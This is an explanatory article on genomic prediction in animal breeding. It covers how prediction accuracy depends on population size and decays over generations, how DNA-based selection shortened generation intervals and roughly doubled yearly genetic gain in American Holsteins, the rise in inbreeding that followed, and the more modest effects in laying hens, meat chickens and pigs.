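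More accurate records can make up for having fewer of them. The average of a progeny-tested bull's daughters estimates his merit with an accuracy of about 0.9, which makes it equivalent to a record with a heritability of about 0.81. One such bull therefore provides as much information as nearly three cows with a single record each at a heritability of 0.30. In April 2016, the American reference population contained about 31,000 Holstein bulls with records. With an Me of 15,000, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.79 from the bulls alone. The official evaluations of young bulls for milk had accuracies of roughly 0.85 to 0.89, but they also used pedigrees and the records of about 228,000 cows. Much of the data behind these accurate predictions came from progeny testing.

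### Why small and diverse populations pay more

The number of independent segments depends on how diverse a population is. Geneticists measure diversity by the effective population size, the number of animals in an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate. There are millions of Holstein cows, but Pocrnic, Lourenco and colleagues (2016), in *Dimensionality of genomic information and performance of the Algorithm*, estimate the breed's effective size at 149, a line of meat chickens' at 44 and pigs' at between 32 and 48. Animals in populations with a small effective size inherit long stretches of DNA from a few common ancestors, so a model has fewer separate segments to evaluate. Pocrnic and colleagues found that about 14,000 independent dimensions capture 98% of the marker variation in Holsteins, compared with about 4,100 in pigs.

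The success of a computing shortcut supports the idea that the information in a breed is limited. The relationship method inverts a matrix with a row for every animal, which would take several weeks for 570,000 Holsteins. Pocrnic and colleagues describe a shortcut that does the full calculation for fewer than 20,000 of the animals and treats the rest as combinations of them. It takes less than two hours and loses no accuracy.

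A wild or traditional population with many ancestors has more and shorter shared segments, so it needs more records for the same accuracy. Small breeds have too few animals to record. The American reference population of April 2016 included only 451 Guernsey bulls. If Guernseys had an Me of 5,000, as pigs do, those bulls would give an accuracy of about 0.26, against 0.79 for the Holstein bulls. Guernsey breeders can't simply use the Holstein estimates, because marker effects differ between the two breeds.

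Breeding organisations have responded by pooling their data. Five European breeder-owned companies formed EuroGenomics in 2009 to share marker data on their reference bulls, and the pool had grown to about 33,000 bulls by 2016. American organisations exchange data with partners in Canada, Italy, Britain and elsewhere. These organisations compete to sell semen, so their willingness to share data suggests that one country's records are not enough.

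### How far to trust the formula

The formula is better at showing how accuracy changes with its inputs than at predicting the accuracy of a particular programme. Daetwyler and colleagues assumed unrelated individuals, independent genes and effects that add up, and they described their result as an upper bound. Dekkers, Su and Cheng (2021), in *Predicting the accuracy of genomic predictions*, add that markers may not capture all the genetic variance, which would lower the limit.

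The larger difficulty is Me, which nobody can observe directly. One common formula is 2 × effective population size × genome length, and another divides that figure by a logarithm. For an effective size of 149 and a genome of 30 Morgans (the unit of genetic length), typical of cattle, they give about 8,900 and 1,400. With 10,000 records at a heritability of 0.30, the predicted accuracy is then either 0.50 or 0.83. In Korean Hanwoo beef cattle, *Predictive performance of genomic selection methods for carcass traits* reports observed accuracies between these two predictions. Dekkers and colleagues recommend that breeders estimate Me from the accuracy they achieve in their reference population. An established programme can do this, but one still deciding whether to start has no such data.

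Small reference populations often give higher accuracy than the formula predicts. Pocrnic, Lourenco and colleagues (2019) note in *Accuracy of genomic BLUP when considering a genomic relationship matrix* that field studies reach moderate accuracy with little data but need much more to improve on it. This is probably because the candidates are often close relatives of the reference animals. A calf shares whole chromosome segments with its father and his other offspring, so a model can predict it fairly well without knowing the effect of each small piece of DNA. Accuracy that comes from close kinship declines over time.

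### Why accuracy decays

A model that predicts one generation well will predict the next less well, and its accuracy usually keeps falling until breeders retrain it. Several processes cause the decline.

When an animal makes sperm or eggs, each pair of its chromosomes exchanges pieces, a process called recombination. This can separate a marker from the gene whose effect it stood for. Such separation is rare when the two lie very close together, so the associations that a whole breed shares fade slowly. The long segments that close relatives share break up much faster. The expected share of an ancestor's DNA halves with every generation, so the accuracy of predictions from pedigree alone should be multiplied by the square root of one half, a loss of about 29% per generation.

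Selection also changes gene frequencies. Once every candidate carries the good version of a gene, the marker for that gene no longer helps to rank them. The differences that remain come from genes whose effects the model estimated poorly. Selection also creates marker-gene associations that didn't exist in the animals or plants used for training.

Wolc and colleagues measured the decline in accuracy in a commercial line of brown-egg hens. A model trained on early data predicted the next generation with an average accuracy of 0.43 and the one after that with 0.33. This 23% loss is not much less than would be expected from pedigree alone, and they attribute it mainly to the loss of close relationships with the training birds. Retraining the model with the intervening generation's records raised the accuracy to 0.49. Without retraining, the accuracy after five generations was still about 0.52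 for the four traits that seemed to depend on the fewest genes, but only 0.23 for the four that seemed to depend on the most.

An experiment with maize separates the effect of selection from the other causes. In *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces* (2025), Polzer, Auinger and colleagues trained a model on 899 lines from three landraces (traditional farmers' varieties) grown in up to 11 environments. They split the 20 best lines from one landrace into two groups and put each group through the same three rounds of selection for taller young plants, with the last two based on DNA alone. They then grew lines from every round in the field and compared the plants with the predictions.

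For the height of young plants, the model's accuracy was 0.41 in unselected lines. In one group it was 0.45 after the first round of selection, 0.24 after the second and 0.28 after the third. In the other group it was 0.28, about zero and 0.39 after the same rounds. Accuracy stayed between 0.43 and 0.61 for flowering time, which was not selected for, and for final height, which was meant to stay constant. All these traits went through the same recombination and loss of relatedness, so selection is the best explanation for the difference. However, the figures are very uncertain because each is based on only about 100 lines. The fall in the first group was not statistically significant, and the recovery in the second is hard to explain.

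Retraining with newer lines usually improved predictions. When Polzer and colleagues predicted lines from the third round, adding 100 lines from the first round to the training data raised the accuracy from 0.28 to 0.33 in one group and from 0.39 to 0.47 in the other. Training on those 100 lines alone gave accuracies of 0.26 and 0.42, about as good as training on the 794 older lines. But adding lines from the second round instead lowered the accuracy in the second group to 0.34.

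The speed of the decline varies widely. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* reports that Hollifield and colleagues found accuracy in commercial pigs fell by 19% for growth and 41% for fitness traits between the first and ninth generations after training. In the simulations of *Optimizing progeny allocation strategies in breeding schemes while updating genomic prediction models*, accuracy fell to nearly zero within four generations, and one model update restored it to about 0.75.

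The size of the reference population probably explains part of the gap. Hidalgo, Lourenco and colleagues argue in *Changes in genomic predictions when new information is added* that accuracy is high and persistent once there are enough data to estimate the effects of nearly every independent segment of the genome. American Angus cattle have about 10,000 such segments. Large breeding companies can collect enough data, and have genotyped more than 200,000 animals in some lines of pigs and chickens. A small programme that depends on close relatives for its predictions will have to retrain its model more often.

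### Why recording cannot stop

Wolc and colleagues recommend retraining the model every generation in closed populations such as their hens. Some geneticists had hoped that breeders could train a model once and then stop measuring traits that are expensive or slow to record, but Wolc and colleagues call this unrealistic.

Breeders also need new records to estimate how much genetic variation remains. Hidalgo (2021) found that heritability in a pig population fell by about 25% for fitness traits and 50% for growth over ten years of genomic selection. If heritability falls from 0.30 to 0.15 while environmental variation stays the same, the genetic standard deviation in the breeder's equation falls by about 36%. Each record also becomes less informative, so prediction accuracy falls. Misztal and Gowane warn that breeders who keep using old estimates will overestimate their gains and may let fitness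 traits deteriorate without noticing.

Genomic prediction weakens the incentive to collect the records it depends on, because a farmer can now get an evaluation for a heifer that has never given milk. Wiggans and colleagues worried that a decline in milk recording would reduce future accuracy. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding now pays dairy record processing centres for their data and gives contributors a discount on evaluation fees. According to Wiggans and Carrillo, the Holstein reference population is already so large that older animals add little to it, but younger ones still improve it.

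This recording costs money every year, but it doesn't have to delay the next mating. In crops, the records come mainly from plot trials, which don't have to delay the next cross either. New traits are harder to predict, because a model has nothing to learn from until enough animals have been both genotyped and measured. Feed efficiency is a current example. Weighing what each cow eats is expensive, so the evaluations that the council introduced in 2020 for all genotyped animals rest on a small number of measured animals. Wiggans and Carrillo think countries would gain most from sharing their data on this trait.

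## Did genomic prediction speed up dairy cattle breeding?

Yes. American Holsteins, the best-documented case, improve about twice as fast as they did just before official DNA-based evaluations began in 2009. Most other breeds gained less. Some of the speed-up would probably have happened without DNA tests. Holsteins are also becoming inbred faster than before.

### What a progeny test spent its years on

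The table breaks down the fastest timetable for a progeny test, from a bull's birth to the birth of his first sons by top cows.

| Bull's age | What happens | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 months | The bull grows up | Biology |
| 12–15 months | The breeder arranges test matings | Organisation |
| 15–24 months | Sample cows carry his daughters | Waiting for records |
| 24–48 months | His daughters grow up, become pregnant and calve | Waiting for records |
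| 48–54 months | His daughters give milk for six months | Waiting for records |
| 54–63 months | Top cows carry his first sons | Biology |

Biology takes up 21 of the 63 months, and waiting for records takes up 39. The daughters' growth counts as waiting because the breeder needed it only to evaluate their father.

In practice, breeders used fathers of bulls that were on average 22 months older than this, partly out of habit. Van Tassell and Van Vleck calculated in *Estimates of Genetic Selection Differentials and Generation Intervals* (1991) that Holsteins could have gained 96 kg of milk a year, but gained much less because generation intervals were longer than necessary.

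The test was slow but accurate, at least for milk. If a bull has n daughters by unrelated cows, the accuracy of their average as a guide to his breeding value is:

accuracy = √(n ÷ (n + k)), where k = (4 − h²) ÷ h²

The formula works because a daughter gets only half of her father's breeding value. Differences between fathers therefore explain just h²/4 of the variation among cows, and averaging over many daughters shrinks the rest. At a heritability of 0.30, typical of milk yield, 53 daughters give an accuracy of 0.9. *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle* (Guinan, 2021) reports a heritability of only 0.04 for daughter pregnancy rate, which measures how readily a bull's daughters conceive. At that heritability, a bull would need 422 daughters to reach the same accuracy.

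Breeders could therefore select well for milk but badly for fertility. According to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, the yearly milk yield of American Holsteins rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, but cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. Throughout this period, researchers at the University of Minnesota kept an unselected line of Holsteins under the same management as a selected line. The unselected cows' yield and fertility did not change, so most of the rise in milk was genetic, and breeders achieved it without genomic prediction.

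### The switch to DNA

Official genomic evaluations began in January 2009 for American Holsteins and Jerseys, about a year after the first commercial marker chip went on sale. Brown Swiss followed that August, Ayrshires in 2013 and Guernseys in 2016. According to CDCB, breeding companies could now sell a bull's semen when he was a year old, instead of waiting until he was four or five for progeny-test results. Farmers accepted the young bulls quickly. Guinan reports that genotyped young bulls accounted for more than half of American artificial inseminations in 2012 and 73% in 2020.

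Dairy breeders could move this fast because they had already done the slow work of collecting data. Cole's 2025 conference paper, *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, notes that milk recording in many Western countries dates back to the end of the 19th century. Early adopters also had stores of frozen semen from old bulls, so they could genotype bulls whose daughters they had recorded long before. A country without those bulls would have had to run thousands of progeny tests before genomic prediction could replace progeny testing. According to *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed to meet specific requirements*, it also helped that Holsteins are fairly closely related worldwide and that breeders could fit the new method into their existing recording schemes.

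### How much faster American Holsteins improved

García-Ruiz and colleagues published the first thorough measurement in 2016, seven years after the launch. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has released the data as *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*. They are averages for six traits: milk, fat and protein yield, udder health (measured by the number of body cells in the milk), length of productive life and daughter pregnancy rate. For each of the four paths from parent to offspring, the researchers estimated the generation interval and the selection differential, which is how much higher the chosen parents' breeding value was, in the trait's own units.

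The average age of bulls' fathers fell from about 7 years to under 2.5, and that of their mothers from about 4 years to nearly 2.5. Yearly gains rose by 50–100% for the three yield traits and three- to fourfold for traits with low heritability.

These results are consistent with the four-path equation, which divides the sum of the four selection differentials by the sum of the four generation intervals, as Schaeffer's calculation does.

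The trade publication The Bullvine reports that the study's four generation intervals totalled 21.4 years in 2009 and 13.5 in 2015. If selection differentials had stayed the same, the shorter intervals would have raised every trait's annual gain by 59%. The increase for yield was close to that, since its differentials changed little. A three- or fourfold increase also requires differentials about 1.9 to 2.5 times as large. Breeders had known little about a young animal's fertility, so the DNA test helped them choose better as well as earlier.

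The large multiples for fertility and health need some caution. These traits had been barely improving or getting worse, so even a small gain could produce a large multiple. The change from decline to improvement matters more than the size of the multiple.

Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit*, applied the same method to net merit, an index that combines yield, health, fertility and other traits into an estimate of lifetime profit in dollars. For Holsteins born in 2011–2016, the published differentials for the four paths were $521, $387, $350 and $32, totaling $1,290. The intervals were 3.1, 5.3, 3.0 and 3.5 years, totaling 14.9. Dividing the total differential by the total interval gives a gain of about $87 a year. The table repeats the calculation for other periods and breeds.

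| Breed | Years of birth | Sum of differentials | Sum of intervals (years) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein | 1991–1995 | $477 | 23.5 | $20 |
| Holstein | 2001–2005 | $576 | 21.6 | $27 |
| Holstein | 2006–2010 | $845 | 21.0 | $40 |
| Holstein | 2011–2016 | $1,290 | 14.9 | $87 |
| Jersey | 2006–2010 | $691 | 21.5 | $32 |
| Jersey | 2011–2016 | $925 | 15.9 | $58 |
| Brown Swiss | 2006–2010 | $584 | 25.2 | $23 |
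| Brown Swiss | 2011–2016 | $609 | 21.6 | $28 |

In their summary, Ruiz-López and colleagues give a larger increase for Holsteins, from $1.80 to $21. Those figures are the amount by which the yearly gain was rising each year. The yearly gain itself slightly more than doubled.

Wiggans and Carrillo found that the average net merit of Holstein bulls on sale rose by $13 a year in 2000–2004, $40 a year in 2005–2009 and $85 a year from 2011. These figures agree with the table, which is reassuring, but the agreement is partly luck because bulls on sale are a small elite and the four-path calculation also covers ordinary cows.

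Wiggans and Carrillo attribute the doubling mainly to shorter generation intervals, but the table only partly supports this. Holsteins would have gained $57 a year with the new intervals and the old differentials, and $61 with the new differentials and the old intervals. Better choice of parents therefore contributed slightly more than shorter intervals, at least up to 2016. The differential for mothers of bulls rose by the largest proportion, from $192 to $350. Mothers of cows contribute very little, because farmers have needed nearly every heifer to replace an older cow.

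### How much would have happened anyway?

Holstein bulls were already improving three times as fast in 2005–2009 as in 2000–2004, before genomic selection could have had much effect. How much of the later speed-up we can attribute to genomic selection depends on what caused this earlier one.

A change in breeding goals probably explains some of the rise in measured gain. Miglior, Chesnais and Van Doormaal (2015), in *Genetic improvement*, report that most countries changed their selection objectives drastically within a decade. As a result, longevity, udder health and fertility began to improve, while production rose at about the same rate as before. Guinan finds signs of the same effect in American Holsteins. Udder health in bulls began to improve in 2000, six years after it entered net merit, and productive life began to improve about six years after its first evaluations. One modern formula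 probably scores bulls of every year, so older bulls would score poorly partly because their breeders had different goals. Measured gain would then rise once breeders adopted the new goal, even if their predictions were no better.

Generation intervals were also shrinking slowly before 2009. The four Holstein intervals fell from a total of 23.5 years in the early 1990s to 21.0 in 2006–2010. Japanese breeders shortened theirs by about 10% between 1993–2003 and 2004–2012, partly by producing heifers through embryo transfer and using early milk records to choose among them, according to *Selection on milk production and conformation traits during the last two decades*.

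The estimated effect of genomic selection depends on what we assume would have happened without it. If the gain in bulls on sale would have stayed at $40 a year, genomic selection added $45 a year. If the gain would have risen by another $27, as it did between the two earlier periods, to $67 a year, genomic selection added only $18 a year.

The first assumption is probably closer to the truth, since a change of goal produces a jump that cannot continue for long. Among cows, USDA compared those born in 2010 with those born in 2005 and found that most traits had improved at the same rate as in the previous five years, or slightly more slowly. But cows lag behind the bulls that father them, so some of the bulls' earlier progress may not have reached those cows yet.

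The fall in generation intervals is much easier to attribute to genomic prediction. The Holstein total had dropped by 2.5 years over about 15 years, then dropped by 6.1 years over about six, just when breeders no longer had to wait for daughters. That drop alone accounts for about 40% more gain. The rest of the doubling came from some mixture of better prediction, more candidates to choose from and trends that had already begun.

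Ayrshire yields began to improve faster in 2009, four years before the breed had official genomic evaluations. Guinan attributes this to producers genotyping their best Ayrshire bulls as soon as other breeds had evaluations. But a genotype is little use for ranking bulls without a model to interpret it, so unless breeders had predictions from elsewhere, the faster improvement may have had a cause other than genotyping. It may also be noise, because there are few Ayrshire bulls.

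### Other breeds and other countries

Guinan's thesis covers five American breeds and more than 27 million cows. The four-path equation assumes a closed population, but commercial farmers buy semen from elite herds, so Guinan instead averaged the breeding values of the animals born each year and measured how fast that average changed. The thesis also gives generation intervals before and after genomic selection, up to 2017 for bulls and 2019 for cows, which the table shows in years.

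| Breed | Fathers of bulls | Mothers of bulls | Fathers of cows | Mothers of cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein | 7.1 → 2.2 | 4.0 → 2.1 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| Jersey | 7.3 → 3.1 | 5.2 → 2.6 | 6.4 → 4.0 | 3.6 → 3.0 |
| Brown Swiss | 8.4 → 5.2 | 5.8 → 3.9 | 7.3 → 4.6 | 4.3 → 3.6 |
| Ayrshire | 7.6 → 5.3 | 5.6 → 4.5 | 9.0 → 7.5 | 4.1 → 3.6 |

The four Holstein intervals now add up to 11.4 years, just over half the old total, while the Ayrshire total fell by only a fifth. In October 2021 the American database held 4.9 million Holstein genotypes, 623,000 Jersey, 63,800 Brown Swiss, 14,700 Ayrshire and 7,400 Guernsey. Predictions are less accurate for small breeds, as the formula for accuracy implies, so their breeders have less reason to trust a young bull.

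The paper based on the thesis was published in 2023. According to Milk SA's summary, *Changes in genetic trends in US dairy cattle*, Holsteins and Jerseys benefited most, and their genetic gain rose by up to 192%, or nearly threefold, depending on the trait. The largest increase in the thesis was almost sixfold. The trends for the other three breeds were hard to interpret because there were too few animals.

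Fertility did not improve in every breed. Guinan found that daughter pregnancy rate in Jerseys has fallen steadily since 1975 in both bulls and cows, with no recovery after 2009. In Holstein bulls it stopped falling around 2008 and has improved slightly since. CDCB (2020) compared cows born in 2015 with cows born in 2010 and found that 13 of 18 fertility estimates across the breeds had worsened. Only Holsteins improved on all three fertility traits. The large gains in low-heritability traits that García-Ruiz and colleagues found are therefore a Holstein result. Genomic prediction speeds up change in the traits breeders select for, and a trait they give little weight can keep getting worse.

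The results for Canadian Holsteins are similar to those for American ones. Lactanet, which runs the Canadian evaluations, reports in *Genetic Progress with Genomics* (2022) that yearly gains in the two national indexes have more than doubled, and that daughter fertility, milking temperament and lactation persistency, which had been getting worse, have started to improve. It says some of the differences come from changes in breeding goals.

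The widest comparison, DairyNZ's *Dairy genetic trends benchmarking report 2022* (2022), found that dairy cattle gained an average across countries of 0.10 genetic standard deviations a year in 2006–2010, 0.18 in 2011–2015 and 0.24 in 2016–2020. DairyNZ warns that the last figure may be too high. Evaluations of the newest animals depend more on genomic predictions, which can be inflated, whereas the fathers of cows born in 2011–2015 all had daughters with records by the time of the study. The safest estimate is therefore that the yearly gain rose by about 80%, and possibly by as much as 140%.

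These averages are about half the rate Schaeffer calculated for progeny testing and less than half the corrected rate for DNA-based selection. The theory predicted the ratio between the two rates correctly but overestimated both, presumably because breeders select for many traits, keep animals for other reasons and do not all adopt new methods at once.

Cole reports that the rate of genetic gain in US Holstein bulls almost doubled for protein yield and rose about 50% for fat yield. Cole also attributes 60% of the rise in protein actually produced per cow over 55 years to genetics, and 67% of the rise since 2009, with management accounting for the rest. This increase in genetics' share is modest for a method that almost doubled the rate of genetic gain in protein, but the estimate has the same weakness as the other splits between genes and management described earlier.

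### France: half the interval, a third more gain

In *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) studied about 7,000 French bulls from three breeds. They compared progeny-tested bulls born in 2005–2010 with bulls born in 2012–2015 and marketed on the basis of genomic evaluations. They measured merit by the French total index, which combines production, functional traits and body type.

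| Breed | Index points per year, before | Index points per year, after | Change in yearly gain | Interval divided by | Change in gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 3.25 | 4.89 | +50% | 1.7 | −12% |
| Normande | 3.42 | 5.85 | +71% | 1.9 | −10% |
| Holstein | 7.77 | 10.31 | +33% | 2.0 | −34% |

The last column is the change in yearly gain divided by the change in the interval. French Holstein parents were 59 months old on average, and the breed gained about 38 points per generation. By 2015 the parents were half as old, and the gain per generation was about 25 points. The true drop is probably somewhat smaller, because intervals were still falling between 2012 and 2015. If the Holstein interval averaged 35 months over those years, the gain per generation fell by 21%.

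Part of the loss is expected from choosing bulls before their daughters have records. If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the fathers' contribution per generation falls by 17%. Doublet and colleagues also found that companies spread matings more evenly, relative to the number of bulls they had. This is prudent when each bull's merit is less certain, but it lowers the selection differential because the best bull fathers a smaller share of the calves. Inbreeding reduces the genetic spread that selection works on. Doublet and colleagues suggest that differences between the breeds come from index formulas and breeding goals. An index that gives more weight to traits that are hard to improve will rise more slowly.

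Generations became shorter in both countries, but the differentials increased only in the United States, so American Holsteins also gained more per generation. The two countries use different indexes, which makes the comparison less exact. The comparison also overstates the effect of genomic prediction in the United States, because the American differentials were already rising before 2009. French Holsteins may have had less room to improve, as they were gaining more than twice as many index points a year as the other French breeds before the switch.

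### Why this step cannot be repeated

Better prediction cannot halve the generation interval of Holstein bulls again. By 2017, a Holstein bull's parents were on average only 2.2 and 2.1 years old when he was born. Wiggans and Carrillo describe these ages as near the biological minimum, and Cole doubts they will fall much further without advanced laboratory techniques.

Some bulls now have sons a little before the usual minimum age of 21 months. Hoard's Dairyman's *Generation intervals in the age of genomics* reports that generation intervals of 1.5 years for fathers are becoming common, which means the bulls are about nine months old at mating. Most Holstein bulls are now the sons of heifers that have never calved. The shortest time from a bull to his daughter's son has fallen from around five years to two years and eight months. According to Cole, such young bulls produce less semen, of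 lower quality, so companies have to keep more of them.

If the parents of all Holstein bulls were 1.5 years old when their sons were born, the total of the four generation intervals would fall from 11.4 to 10.1 years. Annual genetic gain would then rise by 13% if the selection differentials stayed the same. On the same assumption, the earlier reduction from 21.8 to 11.4 years would have raised the gain by 91%.

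The fathers of cows still average four years old when their daughters are born, and farmers could lower that age by using younger bulls. This would bring the elite herds' progress to ordinary farms sooner, but it wouldn't make the elite herds improve faster. Guinan cites work by Dechow and Rogers showing that commercial herds eventually improve at the same rate as the elite herds that supply their semen, but stay some years behind them. The long-run rate depends on the parents of bulls, which are already bred at close to the youngest possible age.

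Better predictions would not add much either, at least for milk, because young bulls' evaluations are already so accurate that perfect prediction would raise the gain by only 12–18%. Better predictions could add more for traits with low heritability and for choosing the mothers of cows. Farmers now often use semen sorted to produce females on their best animals and beef semen on the rest, so they no longer need a dairy heifer from every cow.

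The faster rate of improvement has lasted. Net merit in bulls on sale has risen by about $85 a year since 2011, so each year's bulls are further ahead of where progeny testing would have left them. But the rate rose once and has not kept increasing.

### Inbreeding and lost variation

Geneticists had hoped that genomic selection would slow inbreeding. Breeders can use markers to tell full brothers apart, so they can take the best one from each of several families instead of several from the same family.

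French Holsteins showed the opposite trend. Doublet and colleagues measured inbreeding from pedigrees and from runs of homozygosity, which are long stretches where an animal's two copies of its DNA are identical, usually because both parents inherited them from the same ancestor.

| French Holstein bulls | Before genomic selection | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inbreeding per year, from DNA | 0.08% | 0.55% |
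| Inbreeding per generation, from DNA | 0.39% | 1.36% |
| Inbreeding per year, from pedigree | 0.09% | 0.49% |
| Inbreeding per generation, from pedigree | 0.46% | 1.39% |

The rate of inbreeding per generation tripled. Shorter generations alone would have doubled the yearly rate and left the rate per generation unchanged, so breeders must also have been mating closer relatives. The rate now exceeds the 1% per generation that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats as acceptable.

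Inbreeding in Holsteins seems to have sped up because breeders relied heavily on a few elite bulls, and Doublet and colleagues point to grandfathers mostly from the United States. Runs of homozygosity in Holsteins also became longer, which suggests recent common ancestors. In Montbéliardes, annual genetic gain rose by 50% with no significant rise in inbreeding by either measure. In Normandes, the rate of inbreeding did not change significantly when measured from DNA, but it rose to 0.70% per generation when measured from pedigrees. Genomic selection therefore does not always speed up inbreeding, though Holstein breeders, who all draw on one international pool of bulls, may find faster inbreeding harder to avoid.

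Inbreeding has also risen in American Holsteins. Milk SA gives genomic inbreeding in 2017 as 12.7% for bulls and 7.9% for cows. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* puts the average for genotyped North American Holsteins at 12% in 2011 and 15% in 2016. The Bullvine reports a rise from 5.7% to 15.2% among Holstein bulls between 2010 and 2020, while the number of active bulls fell from 2,734 to 1,079. The levels differ because the sources cover different groups of animals and calculate inbreeding in different ways.

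Inbreeding at this rate would reduce future gain only slightly compared with the doubling of the yearly gain. Inbreeding of 1.36% per generation removes about that share of the remaining genetic variance each generation. Over 25 years, or ten generations at the new speed, about 13% of the variance would disappear, and the genetic standard deviation in the breeder's equation would fall by about 7%. At the old rate and interval, about 2% of the variance would have disappeared over the same period. This calculation leaves out the variance lost to selection, which can use up the variation in the chosen traits much faster than inbreeding does, as Hidalgo found in pigs.

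The effects on the cows may matter more. An inbred calf is more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful variant. Guinan cites Spanish and Irish studies that link higher inbreeding to poorer fertility, one of the traits breeders are using genomic selection to restore. In *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, Misztal and Lourenco list short teats, more calf deaths and greater sensitivity to heat among the problems dairy breeders have noticed since the switch. They describe these as informal industry reports, so nobody yet knows how common the problems are or whether genomic selection caused them.

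DNA data also help breeders limit the damage. Wiggans and Carrillo describe a service that tells farmers how much DNA a cow actually shares with each bull on the market. The service also covers 27 inherited conditions, including one that kills Holstein embryos, so that farmers can avoid mating two carriers. Doublet and colleagues recommend limiting how much each bull contributes to the next generation, and Guinan suggests marking down highly inbred bulls in the selection index. Some diversity survives within the breed. Lawlor, Masuda and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparallel genome changes within subpopulations over time contributed to genetic diversity*, sorted 20,990 American Holsteins into five genetic clusters and concluded that such subpopulations help maintain variation.

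## Did genomic prediction speed up the breeding of other farm animals?

Genomic prediction sped up the breeding of other farm animals, but in most species by less than in dairy cattle, and the evidence is thinner. Much of the dairy speed-up came from no longer waiting for a bull's daughters to give milk, so genomic prediction should help less where breeders never had to wait that long. Laying hens are the most similar to dairy cattle, because only hens lay eggs and breeders need months of egg records to judge a hen. Breeders can weigh pigs, meat chickens, beef cattle and salmon before the animals are old enough to breed, so genomic prediction could save little time in selecting for growth. It could still make selection more accurate in these species, mainly for traits that appear in one sex, late in life or only after slaughter.

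### Laying hens: half the interval

A generation takes a year or more in a conventional breeding programme for laying hens. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* (Sitzenstock, Ytournel and colleagues, 2013) modelled a conventional programme with a generation interval of 14.5 months. Breeders choose cocks based on the records of their mothers and sisters, and hens based partly on their own eggs.

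Wolc, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens*, compared genomic with conventional selection in a line of brown-egg chickens belonging to the breeding company Hy-Line. They split every family at random between two groups. In one group, the breeders continued to choose about 60 cocks and 360 hens from some 4,000 candidates every 56 weeks, after the hens' egg records were in. In the other, they selected on DNA every 28 weeks, using a model trained on 2,708 genotyped birds and the records of 11,486 of their offspring. Hens in the experiment laid their first egg at about 20 weeks, and an egg takes three weeks to hatch, so 28 weeks is close to the minimum generation time.

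The breeders still used the hens' own records, but did not wait for them before breeding from the hens. They chose 150 young hens by their DNA, mated them and hatched the chicks. When the hens were 42 to 46 weeks old and had laid for several months, the breeders re-ranked them and chose the next candidates only from the chicks of the best 50. Those chicks were already 14 weeks old. This method doubled the number of chicks the breeders had to rear.

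Theory predicted that the genomic group would gain 0.43 phenotypic standard deviations per generation, against 0.48 for the conventional group. Because the genomic group went through two generations in the time the conventional group took for one, its predicted gain over the same period was 1.8 times as large. After four genomic generations and two conventional ones, Wolc and colleagues housed the two groups together to compare them. The genomic birds were better for most of the 16 traits in the selection index, and for some, such as egg weight and yolk weight, they had improved about twice as much.

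The genomic hens did worse on the share of days on which a hen lays a saleable egg, which fell in their group and rose in the conventional group. This trait takes months to record, and Wolc and colleagues point out that the breeders had the records when they selected the conventional birds but not when they selected the genomic ones. The genomic hens laid more eggs in total, partly because they started four days earlier, but 5.7% of their eggs had defects, against 4.0% for the conventional hens.

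Inbreeding also rose faster in the genomic group, although the design was meant to keep the yearly rate equal in both groups. Average inbreeding went from 1.9% to 4.1% in the genomic group and from 2.0% to 2.7% in the conventional one. More than half of the genomic group's increase came in the last generation.

This experiment is the best direct evidence outside dairy cattle, because both groups descend from the same families and lived through the same years. However, it used only one line and split it only once. Egg weight and yolk weight are genetically correlated, at roughly 0.6, so their doubling is not two independent results. In simulations of the same design, chance alone made the outcome vary between runs by about 0.4 phenotypic standard deviations after four years. That is an eighth of the total gain expected for a single trait, but it matters more when breeders spread selection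 over 16 traits.

Wolc and colleagues doubt that a company could run the scheme as they did. Some hens had not begun to lay when the breeders needed their eggs, and others laid eggs too small to hatch good chicks. The researchers recommend mating young cocks chosen by their DNA to older hens with their own laying records. If fathers were 28 weeks old and mothers 56, the average interval between generations would fall from 56 weeks to 42. Annual gain would rise by a third if selection were otherwise as good. Büttgen, Simianer and Pook (2025), in *Analysis of different genotyping and selection strategies in laying hen breeding programs*, also see the main opportunity in cocks, which can never have laying records.

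In longer simulations, *Assessment of long-term trends in genetic mean and variance* also finds a substantial increase in gain after a switch to genomic selection, with a similar loss of genetic variance. *Genome to Phenome* (Rexroad, Vallet and colleagues, 2019), a research plan for the US Department of Agriculture, reports that poultry breeders use genomic data to speed up improvement in both laying and meat birds but keep the details confidential, so nobody outside the companies can check the simulated results against commercial flocks.

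### Meat chickens and pigs: better accuracy

Two papers on meat chickens differ on whether genomic prediction can shorten the generation interval. *Genetic aspects of feed efficiency and reduction of environmental footprint in broilers* predicts a fall from 12 months to 6. *Accuracy of genomic prediction for growth and carcass traits* argues that the large reduction seen in dairy cattle would not carry over to these birds. The second view seems more likely for growth, because a meat chicken reaches slaughter weight long before it can breed, so waiting for growth records does not delay breeding. The first could hold for a company that waits for hens' egg records.

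Genomic prediction has a clearer opportunity to improve accuracy. Breeders cannot weigh a bird's breast meat and then breed from the bird, so they estimate the weight from ultrasound scans or from slaughtered relatives. Van Eenennaam and colleagues describe a test on commercial meat chickens in which, for a trait with low heritability, evaluations that combined DNA, pedigree and trait records were 50% more accurate than evaluations without DNA. If selection intensity and generation interval stayed the same, that trait would improve 50% faster.

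Pig breeders were in a similar position. *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed to meet specific requirements* gives their generation interval as 2 to 2.5 years, partly because some countries test a boar's offspring at special stations. A sow can have her first litter at about one year old, so some of that time was avoidable. But according to *Economic aspects of implementing genomic evaluations*, pig schemes already have very short intervals and high selection intensities, and genomic selection is unlikely to change either much. The paper identifies the generally poor accuracy of pig breeding values as the weakness.

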